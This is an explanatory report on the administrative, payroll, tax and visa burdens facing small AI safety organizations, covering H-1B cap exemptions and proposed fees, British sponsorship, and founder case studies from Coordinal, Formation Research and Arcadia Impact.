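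A charity that files no annual return for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption on the day the third return is due. The IRS cannot waive this, and the charity cannot appeal. Spartz Philanthropies, the nonprofit linked to Nonlinear, lost its exemption under this rule. To regain the exemption, a charity has to apply again and pay the $600 fee, and a larger charity also has to show good cause for the lapse if it wants the new exemption backdated. Until the exemption is restored, donors cannot deduct new gifts and the charity may owe income tax. Very small charities only have to file a short online form each year, but they can lose their exemption this way too, because founders may assume that a charity with no income doesn't have to file.

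### The first-year bill

The contributions below are calculated from the rates above. The other costs are assumptions: $7,000 a year for payroll services in four countries ($1,000 in the United States, $1,500 each in Britain and Canada, and $3,000 in Germany), $1,500 in legal advice for each person abroad, and $3,000 for the annual returns. These figures exclude insurance and the director's time.

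| Cost | Charity employs everyone | Employer of record for the three abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Employer contributions | $33,400 | $46,400 |
| Employer-of-record fees | None | $21,600 |
| Payroll services | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| Legal advice | $4,500 | None |
| Annual returns | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $47,900 | $72,000 |

The four salaries come to about $371,000, and complying with payroll and tax rules adds 13% or 19%, depending on the approach. A founder who budgets only for salaries will be short by at least half a researcher's salary. A mixed approach, with an employer of record only in Berlin and Toronto, would cost about $54,800 and might suit a director with no time for German filings.

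Now suppose the charity simply sends everyone their pay by bank transfer. It never registers in Germany, keeps calling the Toronto worker a contractor, and misses six months of US payroll payments when a grant is late. It discovers all this after a year. These are the extra costs, on top of the contributions it owed anyway:

- The IRS charges a 10% penalty on the late payments, about $1,800.
- In Germany, an employer that forgot to deduct the employee's share can normally recover only the last three months of it. The charity pays the other nine, plus 1% a month in surcharges, for about $15,700.
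- In Canada, the worker's half of the contributions and the penalty come to about $6,000, assuming that the charity cannot recover that half and that the worker makes no claim for vacation pay.
- Accountants and lawyers charge an assumed $10,000 to sort it out.

The total is about $33,500, more than twice the $14,500 that payroll services, advice and returns would have cost. It includes nothing for London because the researcher there owed the tax.

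The workers have reasons to notice if a founder doesn't pay the required contributions. The Berlin researcher needs health insurance from the first day, and the Toronto worker may apply for unemployment benefits when the grant ends. By then the charity would owe a year of contributions and may already have spent the grant money meant to cover them.

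## The H-1B rules and the hiring of researchers from abroad

The four-person charity had no visas to arrange, because everyone could already work where they lived. If the director now wanted the Berlin researcher, a German citizen, to move to California on a salary of $130,000, the charity would normally have to petition for an H-1B, which covers jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field.

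### From job offer to first day

US law limits new H-1B workers to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from a US university. Most employers compete for these places in an annual lottery. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a proposal from the Department of Homeland Security, outlines the procedure, which in a normal year runs like this:

1. In March, the employer registers the researcher online with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides petitions. This costs $215, and the employer must have a real job to offer.
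2. If there are too many registrations, USCIS holds a draw. Since February 2026 the draw has favored better-paid jobs. A job at the lowest of four official wage levels gets one entry, and a job at the highest gets four.
3. The employer asks the Department of Labor to certify a labor condition application, in which it promises to pay at least the required wage. This takes about a week, but a new employer may first have to prove that its tax number is genuine.
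4. Employers whose candidates win a place have at least 90 days from 1 April to file the petition itself. USCIS can take months to decide, or 15 business days for an extra $2,965.
5. A researcher who is abroad then applies for the visa at a US consulate.
6. The job can start on 1 October, when the government's new fiscal year begins.

If a company makes an offer in January, the researcher can start in October. If it makes the offer in April, it has missed registration, and the researcher cannot start until October of the following year, about 18 months later.

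The researcher may also lose the lottery. When the government proposed the weighting in 2025, it estimated that a candidate would have a 31% chance of being selected for a job at the second-lowest wage level and a 61% chance for one at the highest. At 31% a year, almost half of candidates would still not have been selected after two lotteries. The odds have probably improved, because registrations fell sharply after the government introduced a $100,000 charge in September 2025.

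The employer must keep its promise to pay the required wage in cash for as long as the job lasts, and it still owes the salary if a late grant leaves the researcher with nothing to do. Free housing and travel do not count toward that wage, so the $1,000 a month that Nonlinear offered Chloe would have been far below it.

### Which nonprofits can skip the lottery

Cap-exempt employers can file a petition at any time of year, and the researcher can start as soon as USCIS approves it and the consulate issues the visa. These employers include universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, government research organizations and nonprofit research organizations. The last category is usually the relevant one for a small AI safety lab.

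A lab has to prove that it is a nonprofit, by showing an IRS letter that recognizes its tax exemption, and that research is one of its fundamental activities. Until January 2025, research had to be the organization's main activity. The current test is looser, so a group can also run courses or advise governments. Both basic and applied research count, including research in the social sciences and humanities, so AI policy research can qualify as well as technical work.

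USCIS does not keep a list of approved research organizations, so the lab makes its case in each petition, typically with its founding documents, publications, research grants, budget and a description of its staff's work. A group that has a dozen papers and spends most of its payroll on researchers should have little trouble. One that mostly runs events or trains newcomers has a weak case, even if it is a charity that works only on AI safety, and would have to use the lottery as a company does.

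The IRS letter can delay a new lab longer than the visa does. The IRS can take more than six months to issue the letter, and the lab cannot include it in a petition until it arrives, even if the IRS later backdates the exemption. A lab that waits to apply for charitable status until it finds a foreign candidate may therefore delay the hire by half a year.

Cap-exempt status also belongs to the job, so a researcher who has worked only for a cap-exempt nonprofit needs one of the 85,000 places to move to a company. If a US lab became a company, as Apollo Research did in January, its cap-exempt staff would have to enter the lottery. They could work part-time for the new company without using a place, but only while they kept their exempt job. A lab planning such a change should count its cap-exempt staff before it sets a date, and may want to keep the nonprofit as their employer for a year or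 two.

A company can share in the exemption only by petitioning for a researcher who will spend at least half their time working at a university or research nonprofit, on duties that further that institution's own work. This suits a real collaboration, but merely having desk space at a university would not qualify the researcher.

### Who petitions for a sponsored project

Immigration rules do not mention fiscal sponsorship, so the general rules on employers apply. Under Model A, the sponsor employs the project's staff and therefore files the petition. USCIS would then presumably ask whether research is a fundamental activity of the sponsor. A sponsor whose projects mostly do research could cite their papers as evidence, since the projects' research is legally the sponsor's own work. A sponsor that hosts film workshops, food banks and a single AI lab would find it harder to show that research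 is fundamental to what it does.

Under Model C, the employer is the project's own entity, which has no charitable status and would have to go through the lottery.

A founder choosing a host should therefore ask whether it has had a cap-exempt petition approved before, and for what kind of job. Rethink Priorities is itself a research organization and has already obtained visas for people in its sponsored projects.

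An organization that leaves its host becomes a different employer, so it normally has to file its own H-1B petition and support the cap exemption with its own evidence. The researcher can usually start work for the new employer once it has filed, without waiting for a decision, but a new charity cannot file a cap-exempt petition until it has its IRS letter.

If the host collapses, a researcher on an H-1B has less time than their colleagues to find another job. H-1B workers who lose their jobs currently get up to 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave the country. *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (De Guzman, 2026) describes a proposal that would make some of them immediately removable. A promise of 90 days' notice in the sponsorship agreement would help such a worker much more than an American one.

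### The $100,000 charge and the proposed $103,265 fee

In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on certain new H-1B petitions for workers coming from abroad. It did not apply to renewals or to foreigners already in the country on student visas (Reuters, *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year*, 2026). Universities and research nonprofits had no general exception (McKenzie, *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee*, 2026). A charity that brought in a researcher from Berlin that winter would have owed the payment whether or not its petition was subject to the H-1B lottery.

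The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In December 2025, a federal court in Washington ruled for the government in a case brought by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, according to the National Law Review. On 8 June 2026, a judge in Massachusetts ruled against the government. According to Fisher Phillips' *DHS Proposes New $100K H-1B Fee Through Formal Rulemaking*, the judge found that the payment was a tax Congress had not authorized, and that the government had skipped the normal rulemaking process and failed to consider the effect on sectors that rely on these workers.

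The government appealed and asked to keep collecting the payment during the appeal. The appeals court refused on 24 July (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). It has not yet decided whether the payment is legal, and a second appeals court is reviewing the Washington case. The order was due to expire in September, but Trump extended it by a year, to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*). For now employers do not have to pay, but DHS has said it will resume collection if the Massachusetts ruling is overturned.

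In August 2026 DHS proposed a separate fee of $103,265, using a different legal power and the formal process that the judge had found missing. It divided $8.78 billion in yearly immigration costs by the 85,000 places in the lottery. The differences from the first charge matter a good deal to AI safety groups:

| | $100,000 charge (2025) | Proposed $103,265 fee (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap-exempt research nonprofits | Covered | Exempt |
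| Other nonprofits and small companies | Covered | Covered |
| Hires already in the US on student visas | Exempt | Covered if they need a lottery place |
| Hires from abroad | Covered | Covered if they need a lottery place |
| Status | Courts have blocked collection | Proposal; comments closed 24 September 2026 |

An employer subject to both charges would have to pay both. Fisher Phillips did not see this as an immediate danger because the first charge was about to expire, but it was extended a few weeks later.

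DHS argues that employers can afford the new fee. The median H-1B worker earned $133,000 in 2025, or $798,000 over the usual six-year maximum stay, so the fee is about 13% of the wage bill. But the fee is due when the employer files, so a group with a one-year grant cannot spread it over six years. It would equal 78% of the first year's pay and nearly three-quarters of the first grant Timaeus raised. DHS also cites a study by the economist George Borjas, who found that H-1B workers earn 16.1% less than comparable Americans and concluded that employers would pay a one-time fee of $100,000 to $200,000. A donor-funded group, however, has no profits from which to earn the money back. DHS expects a significant effect on 11,051 small organizations, 76% of those that filed lottery petitions in 2025.

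An employer would also risk paying the fee without getting or keeping the worker. Bo Cooper, an immigration lawyer quoted by McKenzie, notes that the proposal offers no refund if USCIS denies the petition, and that a worker can move to another employer after the first one has paid.

Fisher Phillips expected a final rule to take at least several months. According to Ogletree Deakins, the fee would first apply to lottery petitions filed in 2027. A company that wants a researcher to start in October 2027 can register them in March for $215, because the large fee would be due only when it files the petition. By April it should know more about what it would owe.

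The government has proposed more restrictions since comments closed. In October DHS proposed charging foreign students $70,000 to work in their fields after their studies, plus another $30,000 for those in science and technology, according to Law360's *DHS Eyes Up To $100K Foreign Student Work Program Fee*. USCIS also wants to stop deferring to its own earlier approvals when employers ask to extend a visa, according to Law360's *Feds Propose More Scrutiny For Visa Extension Petitions*. A lab that had already proved its research status might then have to prove it again three years later.

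A wider overhaul could matter more to nonprofit labs than either. IANS's *US prepares wider overhaul of H-1B visas* (2026) reported in August that the plan had gone to the White House for review and that its contents were still secret. When the government first listed the overhaul in 2025, it said it wanted to revise the cap exemptions, among other things. A lab that qualifies for an exemption today therefore has some reason to file soon.

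### The same researcher with three employers

Suppose the researcher gets three offers on 15 January 2027, from a nonprofit lab, a Model A project and a PBC, all in California. The lab has its IRS letter, the project's sponsor can show that it does research, and the PBC has fewer than 26 employees.

| | Nonprofit lab | Sponsored project (Model A) | PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitioner | The lab | The sponsor | The company |
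| Lottery | No | No | Yes |
| Earliest likely start | May or June 2027 | May or June 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| Cost under current rules | $8,900 | $8,900 | $10,200 |
| Cost if the proposed fee takes effect | $8,900 | $8,900 | $113,500 |
| Cost if the $100,000 charge also returns | $108,900 | $108,900 | $213,500 |
| Main risk | USCIS doubts that it is a research organization | The sponsor does not qualify or is slow to act | The researcher loses the draw |

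The costs include the standard government fees, the $2,965 for a fast decision and an assumed $5,000 for a lawyer. The start dates for the lab and the project are estimates. They allow two months for the consulate, which can take much longer. Everything in the project's column is inferred, because it depends on USCIS treating a sponsor like any other employer.

Under current rules, the PBC's disadvantage is mostly the delay and uncertainty of the lottery. The difference in cost is only $1,300, much less than the legal fees for setting up a charity for this purpose. If the new fee takes effect, the difference will grow to about $104,600 for each foreign hire. A group that expects to recruit several people through the lottery would then have a strong reason to remain a nonprofit, at least for its research staff. None of this affects a group if all its recruits already have permission to work.

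A founder who owns more than half of a company can get an H-1B through it, but USCIS approves the first petition and the first extension for only 18 months each. A charity has no owners, so this limit does not apply to its founders, though they still need a board with real power to employ and dismiss them.

The researcher could also stay in Berlin. The charity already pays about $17,700 a year in German contributions for them. If it used an employer of record at $600 a month, the proposed fee would cover more than 14 years of that company's charges. Remote work has drawbacks, such as the nine-hour time difference, and some projects need people in the same room. The researcher can usually visit the US for meetings or a conference without a work visa, but should not spend three months doing their normal job from the California office.

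### Other ways to work in the United States

Nationality is the first thing to check, because citizens of some countries have alternatives to the standard H-1B. Canadians and Mexicans in certain professions can use TN status, which has no lottery. Canadians can apply for it at the border with an offer letter and proof of qualifications. Australians have the E-3 visa, and citizens of Chile and Singapore have their own version of the H-1B. TN status does not allow self-employment, which can exclude a founder who controls the company. Coordinal, another young AI safety group, had a Canadian cofounder whose permission to work was uncertain.

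The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, has no annual limit and is exempt from both six-figure H-1B payments. A scientist without a major international prize has to meet at least three of eight criteria, which include published articles, reviewing other people's work, original contributions of major significance, press coverage and high pay. The petition also needs a written opinion from experts in the field, and most applicants collect detailed letters of support. An established researcher with well-cited papers has a reasonable chance of approval, but new AI safety groups hire a lot of recent graduates, and a graduate with one workshop paper probably does not.

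The J-1 visa is for exchange visitors, including research scholars, interns and trainees. Only organizations that the State Department has approved can sponsor one, so a small lab normally works through a university or an intermediary. That can suit a visiting researcher with a university host. Some J-1 holders must return home for two years before they can get an H-1B or a green card, so an employer that hopes to keep someone should check whether this rule applies before choosing the J-1. McKenzie reports that DHS has limited exchange visitors' and foreign students' stays to four years at a time.

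Graduates of US universities can work in their field for up to three years without an H-1B through Optional Practical Training (OPT). Many early-stage companies rely on these graduates, according to Engine's *Startup News Digest 08/14/26* (2026). Employers have to do little for the first year. The other two years are open only to science and technology graduates, and the employer has to join the government's online system for checking the right to work and sign a training plan. Three years gives a company up to three chances at the H-1B lottery, so OPT has been the easiest route for a PBC. The proposed charge of up to $100,000 would remove most of that advantage.

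Short fellowships fit poorly with the H-1B rules. MATS places new AI safety researchers with mentors for about three months, much less time than the H-1B lottery takes from registration to the first day of work. Paying a stipend instead of a salary does not solve the problem, because immigration officials look at what the person does and who pays for it. A fellow from abroad should ask the program which status other people in their position have used, and have someone confirm that it is open to their nationality before booking travel.

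### Hiring in Britain

A British employer generally needs a sponsor licence before it can offer a foreign researcher a Skilled Worker visa. To get one, it has to be operating lawfully in Britain and show documents such as a bank statement, PAYE registration and a certificate of employers' liability insurance. It also names staff who will manage the licence and report changes to the Home Office. The decision usually takes up to eight weeks, or about ten working days through a faster service when a slot is available.

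For a charity or small company, the licence costs about £600. Each hire then needs a certificate of sponsorship, which costs £525, and the employer may owe a skills charge of £480 a year, though some research jobs are exempt. With that charge and the licence included, a three-year visa would cost the employer about £2,600. The researcher pays roughly £3,900 in visa fees and health surcharge unless the employer covers them. There is no lottery, but the job must pay at least £41,700 or the going rate for the occupation, whichever is higher, with some reductions for people with doctorates.

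Under these rules, the four-person charity's arrangement for its London researcher works only as long as the researcher already has the right to work in Britain. The charity owed no National Insurance because it had no place of business there, but for the same reason it cannot hold a sponsor licence. If the researcher needed sponsorship, the charity would have to set up in Britain and give up the exemption, or find a host that already has a licence. An employer of record would not normally help, because the Home Office restricts sponsorship of workers whom one organization supplies to fill a regular job at another. A fiscally sponsored project is in a better position because it is legally part of the host that employs its staff.

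A sponsor licence does not transfer to a new entity, so a project that leaves its British host must obtain its own before its sponsored staff can move across. The Centre for Effective Altruism listed visas among the tasks that made leaving Effective Ventures slow. If the Home Office revokes a licence, it normally cuts the workers' stay to 60 days.

Several British visas need no licence because the researcher applies without an employer's sponsorship. The Global Talent visa is for leaders and promising people in research and technology, most of whom need an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society. The High Potential Individual visa gives two years, or three with a doctorate, to people who graduated from a listed leading foreign university in the past five years. Foreign graduates of British universities can stay and work for two years, or three with a doctorate. The two-year period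 falls to 18 months for most people who apply from January 2027. A new group can hire people with these visas immediately and get its licence while they work.

### How much visa trouble the field reports

AI safety employers differ in what they offer candidates from abroad. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has said in job advertisements that it sponsors visas for people who work in its office and can hire remotely in most countries. This is probably the most useful kind of notice, because candidates can see that they may still be able to work remotely if they are refused a visa. When an employer writes only "we can sponsor visas", candidates don't learn whether it is cap-exempt, which can determine whether someone abroad starts in June or has to enter a lottery.

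Public accounts of visa trouble at small groups are rare and mostly indirect. One is the Coordinal case, and another is Pace's claim that Chloe's pay at Nonlinear depended on an H-1B. If that was the plan, the timing was a problem, because she left in July 2022 and a worker selected in that year's lottery could not have started before October. Neither case clearly shows a group losing a hire. Groups have little reason to publish such losses, since only the recruiter's emails show that a candidate took another offer instead of waiting.

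### What has to start months ahead

The lead times below combine official processing times with allowances for gathering documents and, where needed, a visa appointment.

| Step | When to begin | If the group starts late |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to the IRS for charitable status | At least seven months before a cap-exempt petition | The lottery is the only way to get an H-1B |
| Check that a fiscal sponsor can file cap-exempt petitions | Before signing the sponsorship agreement | The project may have to change hosts to make one hire |
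| Prepare a lottery registration | January, for a start in October | The researcher waits another year |
| Prepare a cap-exempt petition | Four to six months before the start date | The start date moves back |
| Collect evidence for an O-1 | Five to six months before the start date | A rushed petition is weaker, and a refusal costs more time |
| Apply for OPT | Up to 90 days before graduation, and no later than 60 days after | The graduate loses the right to use it for that degree |
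| Apply for a British sponsor licence | Three to four months before the start date | The employer cannot sponsor the candidate |

The founders can apply for charitable status, vet a fiscal sponsor and get a British sponsor licence before they have a candidate. The other steps depend on the candidate, so the group should ask about nationality and visa status as soon as it makes an offer, or earlier if it asks every applicant the same questions. A founder who learns on 1 April that a new recruit needs to enter the H-1B lottery has missed registration by days and must wait a year for the next one.

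## Coordinal and Formation Research: two founders and their administrative load

In a new group, a founder usually keeps track of deadlines like these. Two founders who wrote publicly in 2026 about their experience had handled such work in opposite ways. Coordinal's founder did most of the administration of his US company himself and wound it down that year. The founder of Formation Research, in London, passed nearly all of the work to other organizations and estimates that the rest took about 5% of his working time.

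### A company set up in a day

Coordinal's founder wanted to automate AI safety research. A researcher would describe an experiment in a sentence or two, and Coordinal's system would set up the computers, write the code, run the experiment and return a report. The founder had finished a MATS fellowship in 2024, left a machine-learning job and joined Catalyze, an incubator that helps founders find each other. By early 2025 he had a cofounder, who acted as chief executive while he ran the technical side.

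They spent much of the first half of 2025 applying for grants and won none. In April an investor who had earlier turned them both down changed his mind after a carefully written email, and they raised $125,000. The investment was a simple agreement for future equity (SAFE), under which an investor pays now and receives shares when the company later raises money at an agreed price. Coordinal's SAFE also let the investor adopt any better terms the company offered to a later investor.

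The founders first needed a legal entity that could take the money, and they could not decide between a nonprofit and a company. The technical founder eventually tired of the question and spent a day setting up a Delaware corporation through Stripe Atlas, an online incorporation service. He was frustrated by how slowly charitable funders replied, and both founders thought a company might raise larger sums faster.

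The work that followed took much longer than a day. He lists payroll, state and federal taxes, email accounts, intellectual property and cofounder agreements, and managing the vendors who did the company's back-office and legal work. Even with this paid help, he still had to choose the vendors, brief them and check what they produced. He doesn't say how many hours any of this took. Some of it will continue while the company is dormant, because a Delaware corporation must file an annual report, pay franchise tax and normally file a federal tax return, even in a year when it does nothing. The SAFE also stays in force.

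Meanwhile he was the company's research engineer and cloud engineer. The product needed live computing power, file storage, user accounts and a safe place to run code written by AI. He later described the combination as three jobs and estimated that filling them at industry rates would have cost close to $1 million a year.

The founders held back on spending the money partly because they were unsure whether the Canadian cofounder was allowed to work in the United States, and partly because they might change direction or need the cash for computing before their next fundraising round. The founder now thinks this frugality was a mistake. Early in 2026 he spent about $30,000 on computing in one month and nearly tripled his system's score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. He wishes he had done this six to ten months earlier, because funders respond to that kind of result. The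 visa question was only one of three reasons for waiting, but an immigration lawyer could probably have answered it for a small part of the $125,000.

### What two cofounder splits required

The cofounders separated in October 2025, on good terms. Each owned half of the company, and the founder says only that undoing such an arrangement cleanly takes time and care. The usual steps in a US company are these:

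1. The person leaving resigns as an officer and director. The company then changes the signatories on its bank account and the access to its payroll, email and cloud accounts.
2. The company takes back any shares the person has not yet earned. Founders commonly earn their shares over four years and get none if they leave within the first.
3. Both sides confirm in writing who owns the code, the name and any unpublished work.
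4. The company settles the final pay and expenses, and each side normally gives up any legal claims against the other.
5. The company tells its investors, whose agreement may give them a say.

Suppose a founder with half the shares leaves a company that uses the common four-year schedule. They keep nothing if they leave after five months, but if they leave after eighteen months they keep three-eighths of their half, or almost 19% of all the shares. If the founders never agreed on a schedule, the departing founder keeps the full half, and a new investor would buy into a company half-owned by someone who no longer works there.

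Equal ownership makes every step harder because neither founder can outvote the other. If they are also the only two directors, the person leaving can block the terms of their own departure. A Delaware court can appoint an outsider to break a deadlock, but the legal fees could easily use up much of what a company with $125,000 has left. Coordinal avoided this because both cofounders behaved well, which the founder partly credits to the norms of the AI safety community. Founders who don't want to depend on goodwill can give one founder slightly more than half the votes or appoint a third director they both trust.

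US law generally gives an employer the copyright in code that an employee writes for the job, but a company needs a separate signed assignment to own code written by a contractor, or by a founder before the company existed. Coordinal's founder had built a prototype before he incorporated. In August 2025 he and his cofounder built separate products in parallel, one of them a set of extensions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. By the end the codebase had about 350,000 lines and was one of the company's few valuable assets. Unclear ownership of any part of it could have deterred a buyer or a funder.

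He began working with another cofounder in November 2025 and parted from him in late January. This split involved slightly less administration, but agreeing on the intellectual property wording and fair compensation for the work still took time and money. Two people trying out a partnership can settle both points beforehand in a short agreement that covers pay during the trial, who owns the code and when any right to shares starts.

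He had also parted from an earlier collaborator at Catalyze in January 2025, before there was a company, and he mentions no legal work from that separation. This is a reason to try out a cofounder before incorporating. A charity has no shares to divide at any stage, but the questions about intellectual property and final pay remain.

### What Coordinal's founder blames

The founder draws six main lessons from the failure, none of them mainly about administration. He thinks large AI companies build most safety tools by default and faster than an outsider can. Several of his product's features soon appeared in Claude Code. He was always fundraising, was too proud to give funders the numerical estimates of impact they wanted, and took on too many jobs. He built for himself and rarely showed the product to anyone. A friend who finally tried the application in February 2026 could not work out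 how to use it. He also says he ignored his instincts about his cofounders and should have ended both partnerships sooner.

Money gets at least as much blame as administration. More than half of the $125,000 went to computing and contractors, leaving less than $62,500 for salaries. Over six months, that would pay two people at most about $5,200 a month each before payroll taxes, well below what engineers earn in the San Francisco Bay Area. He was also spending about $5,000 a month of his own savings. He suspects that a grant too small for the work can do harm by keeping a founder trying without enough money to succeed.

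Administration still made some of these problems worse. Building the organization was one of three jobs he was doing at once, and each split with a cofounder created legal work as well as taking time. He wonders whether he should have skipped the organization and taken independent funding with a loose affiliation, which would have meant much less paperwork. That is often realistic for a single researcher, since some funders pay individuals or accept a host organization.

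His last budget suggests how he would have divided the work with more money. In early 2026 he asked Coefficient Giving for about $1 million for a year, to cover three engineers or researchers, two full-time-equivalent contractors, a half-time chief operating officer and $250,000 of computing. He does not explain the half-time post, but it was probably because he had spent a year running payroll and taxes between engineering tasks. If everyone in the budget had cost the same, the post would have come to about $68,000, or 7% of the total. Coefficient Giving turned him down in April, citing a lack of research experience, so it is not known whether a half-time post would have been enough.

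### Formation Research hands the work over

Formation Research also began with one person. Its founder was finishing a master's degree in AI when he completed BlueDot Impact's 2024 course and ticked a box to say he wanted to start an organization. The course lead invited him to work on the idea together. BlueDot gave him a small grant and eight weeks of support in a shared London office for AI safety groups, where he planned the organization and applied for longer-term funding. He first studied lock-in, the risk that a harmful state of the world becomes permanent, and later moved to secret loyalties, where an AI system covertly serves a particular person or group.

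BlueDot introduced him to Impact Ops, the British operations provider, which helped him with fiscal sponsorship and the later spin-out, administered his grants and handled contracts. He thinks the work would have taken up a lot of his time without BlueDot and Impact Ops, and that with them it took about 5%, or two hours of a 40-hour week. He needed roughly nine months of full-time work to make solid progress on the organization. Over that period, two hours a week adds up to about 78 hours, or two working weeks.

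He kept the job of finding trustees for himself. Before he had any legal need for them, he wrote a document describing the role of an unofficial trustee, who would attend a meeting of about an hour each quarter and sometimes review a document and answer questions in a group chat. He gave it to people whose judgement he valued, and several agreed. When the organization needed real trustees, he asked the same people, and some accepted. He therefore knew how his trustees worked with him before they had legal power over the organization. This approach would suit almost any new charity, and it takes little more than the time to write the document and hold four meetings a year.

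The 5% covers only the founder's time, and he does not say what Impact Ops charged or who paid. Impact Ops grew from three cofounders to a staff of 11 in its first two years, or one employee for every four or five clients. Its income in those two years averaged roughly $20,000 per client, though a large charity that outsources its accounts will have paid far more than a one-person start-up.

Impact Ops is also closely connected to SparkWell, one of the field's sponsorship programs. An Impact Ops cofounder left and now runs SparkWell day to day. Impact Ops's chief executive advises SparkWell, which pays Impact Ops for bookkeeping. Both organizations were open about the connection, and a small field will always have some of this overlap. But a founder who asks a provider to recommend a sponsor should also ask how the two are related.

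### Why the contrast proves little

Formation Research's founder was still recruiting a founding team when he gave his estimate of five percent. With no staff, he had no sick pay to calculate, few employment contracts to write, no visas to arrange and no cofounder to fall out with over shares. His estimate therefore covers setting up a legal entity and managing grants for about one person. The payroll rules for a team like the four-person charity's would add to it, even with a good provider.

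The two groups differed in many other ways:

| | Coordinal | Formation Research |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Britain |
| Legal form | Delaware company | Sponsored project, then its own entity with trustees |
| Early funding | $125,000 from investors, no grants | Small grant from BlueDot, then further applications |
| Team | Two cofounders in succession | Solo founder |
| Work | Software platform with heavy computing costs | Research |
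| Administration | Founder, with vendors he managed | BlueDot and Impact Ops |
| Founder's estimate of his share | None | About 5% of working time |
| Position in 2026 | Dormant | Recruiting its first team |

Any of these differences could explain why one founder found administration heavy and the other did not. Legal form probably matters most. Coordinal had shares, SAFE and cofounder agreements to handle because it was a company, and a US charity could not simply have hosted it. SparkWell has told for-profit founders that it cannot support them directly, though it might host a charitable part of their work. Coordinal could still have bought more help, but only with money it also needed for computing.

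Both accounts also rely on memory, and only one gives a figure, the 5%. Formation Research's founder published no time log, and he was thanking people who had helped him, which may have made the remaining work seem smaller. Coordinal's founder was writing shortly after burning out, when everything may have seemed heavier. The accounts are still good evidence of which tasks came up, since neither founder had much reason to invent them. They also show that a solo founder in Britain could complete sponsorship and a spin-out while spending most of his time on other things. They cannot show whether Coordinal would have survived with Impact Ops, or whether Formation Research would have stalled without it.

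### A new team inside Arcadia Impact

A third account, *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026), describes the first four months of an alignment research team at Arcadia Impact, a London organization that already ran research programs. The team had eight people and did not need a new legal entity. It worked closely with the UK government's AI Security Institute, which funded it.

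Even so, the research lead's job soon included a lot besides research. Draganov was participating in one of Arcadia's programs when the organization brought him in to help with the funding application. His role grew as there was more to do, and by June 2026 he was both research lead and programme manager. Recruitment took a good deal of his time. The team paid 50 applicants about $200 each, around $10,000 in total, for a four-hour test in which they wrote a research proposal, and then graded the proposals anonymously. If each proposal took 20 minutes to grade, grading alone would have taken about 17 hours. Draganov is pleased with the people they hired but says he wasted a lot of time on leads of uneven value.

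The team was already advertising for a programme manager to help build and run the team and an associate for communications and operations, who would take over some of this work. They would be two of a team of ten. Draganov and Robertson wrote partly to attract applicants, so they had reason to present the team well but little reason to exaggerate how much management it needed.

Arcadia's case shows two kinds of work that are not separated in the other accounts. A sponsor, provider or other existing organization can take over payroll, tax and contracts. The team itself still has to choose colleagues, divide up tasks and report to funders, and this work grows with each person who joins. Formation Research has outsourced most of its payroll, tax and contract work and has had little of the other kind so far. Its founder's 5% administrative load would therefore be a poor guide for a group about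 to hire seven researchers at once, as Arcadia did.

### What surveys of university researchers measured

No one has published a survey of how much time founders of AI safety groups spend on administration. The best measured comparison comes from US universities. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and the research institutions they fund, surveyed principal investigators, the researchers who lead funded projects, in 2005, 2012 and 2018. The 2018 survey, whose main report came out in 2020, was the newest listed in *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, March 2025). Researchers estimated in 2018 that meeting requirements took 44.3% of their time for federally funded research, about 12 hours a week, up from 42.3% in 2012.

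The sample was large but selective. The partnership invited 56,869 researchers, of whom 11,167 (20%) took part, according to the University of Miami's *FDP Meeting* (2018). Researchers who were frustrated by paperwork may have been more likely to respond. The partnership also invited only researchers who had funding, so the results leave out the time that unsuccessful applicants spend on proposals. Someone in the position of Coordinal's founder, who went through months of failed grant applications, would not have been in the sample.

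Schneider, Ness and colleagues (2014), in *2012 Faculty Workload Survey*, explain what the percentage includes. They had 13,453 respondents, who divided their federal research time like this:

| Activity | Share of research time |
|---|---|
| Writing proposals | 15.4% |
| Administration before the award | 5.7% |
| Administration after the award | 13.6% |
| Writing reports | 7.6% |
| Active research | 57.7% |

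More than a third of the load was therefore writing proposals, which most founders would call fundraising. Formation Research's founder describes his funding applications separately and seems to leave them out of his 5%. His figure is also a share of all his working time, while the survey's 44.3% is a share of research time alone, or about 27 hours a week if 44.3% is 12 hours.

The gap is much smaller when the figures cover similar work. If the 2012 proportions still held in 2018, the university researchers spent about five and a half of the 12 hours on administration before and after the award. Formation Research's founder spent about two hours a week. On this rough adjustment, the researchers spent less than three times as long as he did, whereas comparing 44.3% with 5% would suggest a ninefold difference.

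The tasks behind those hours still differ. A university handles payroll, taxes and insurance, so its researchers' hours went to managing project budgets, supervising staff, certifying how they had spent their time, and following rules on animals, human subjects and laboratory safety. Most AI safety research involves no animals and little laboratory work, so the closest match is probably the 27% of the 2012 respondents who dealt only with finances, personnel and time certification. They still lost an average of 40% of their research time. Federal grants also carry far more rules than philanthropic ones. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) found that 62% of the federal research rules adopted or substantially changed since 1991 dated from 2014 to 2024.

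The surveys are more useful as evidence about delegation. In 2012, researchers thought adequate help would free up about four hours a week and cut their administrative share from 42% to 31%, so they expected to keep nearly three-quarters of the load. One reason is that the load is spread across many tasks. Licitra explains in *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* that the partnership found no single task, or small group of tasks, that caused most of it. Taking over one form therefore saves little time, but a provider that handles a whole set of related tasks, as Impact Ops did, may save more.

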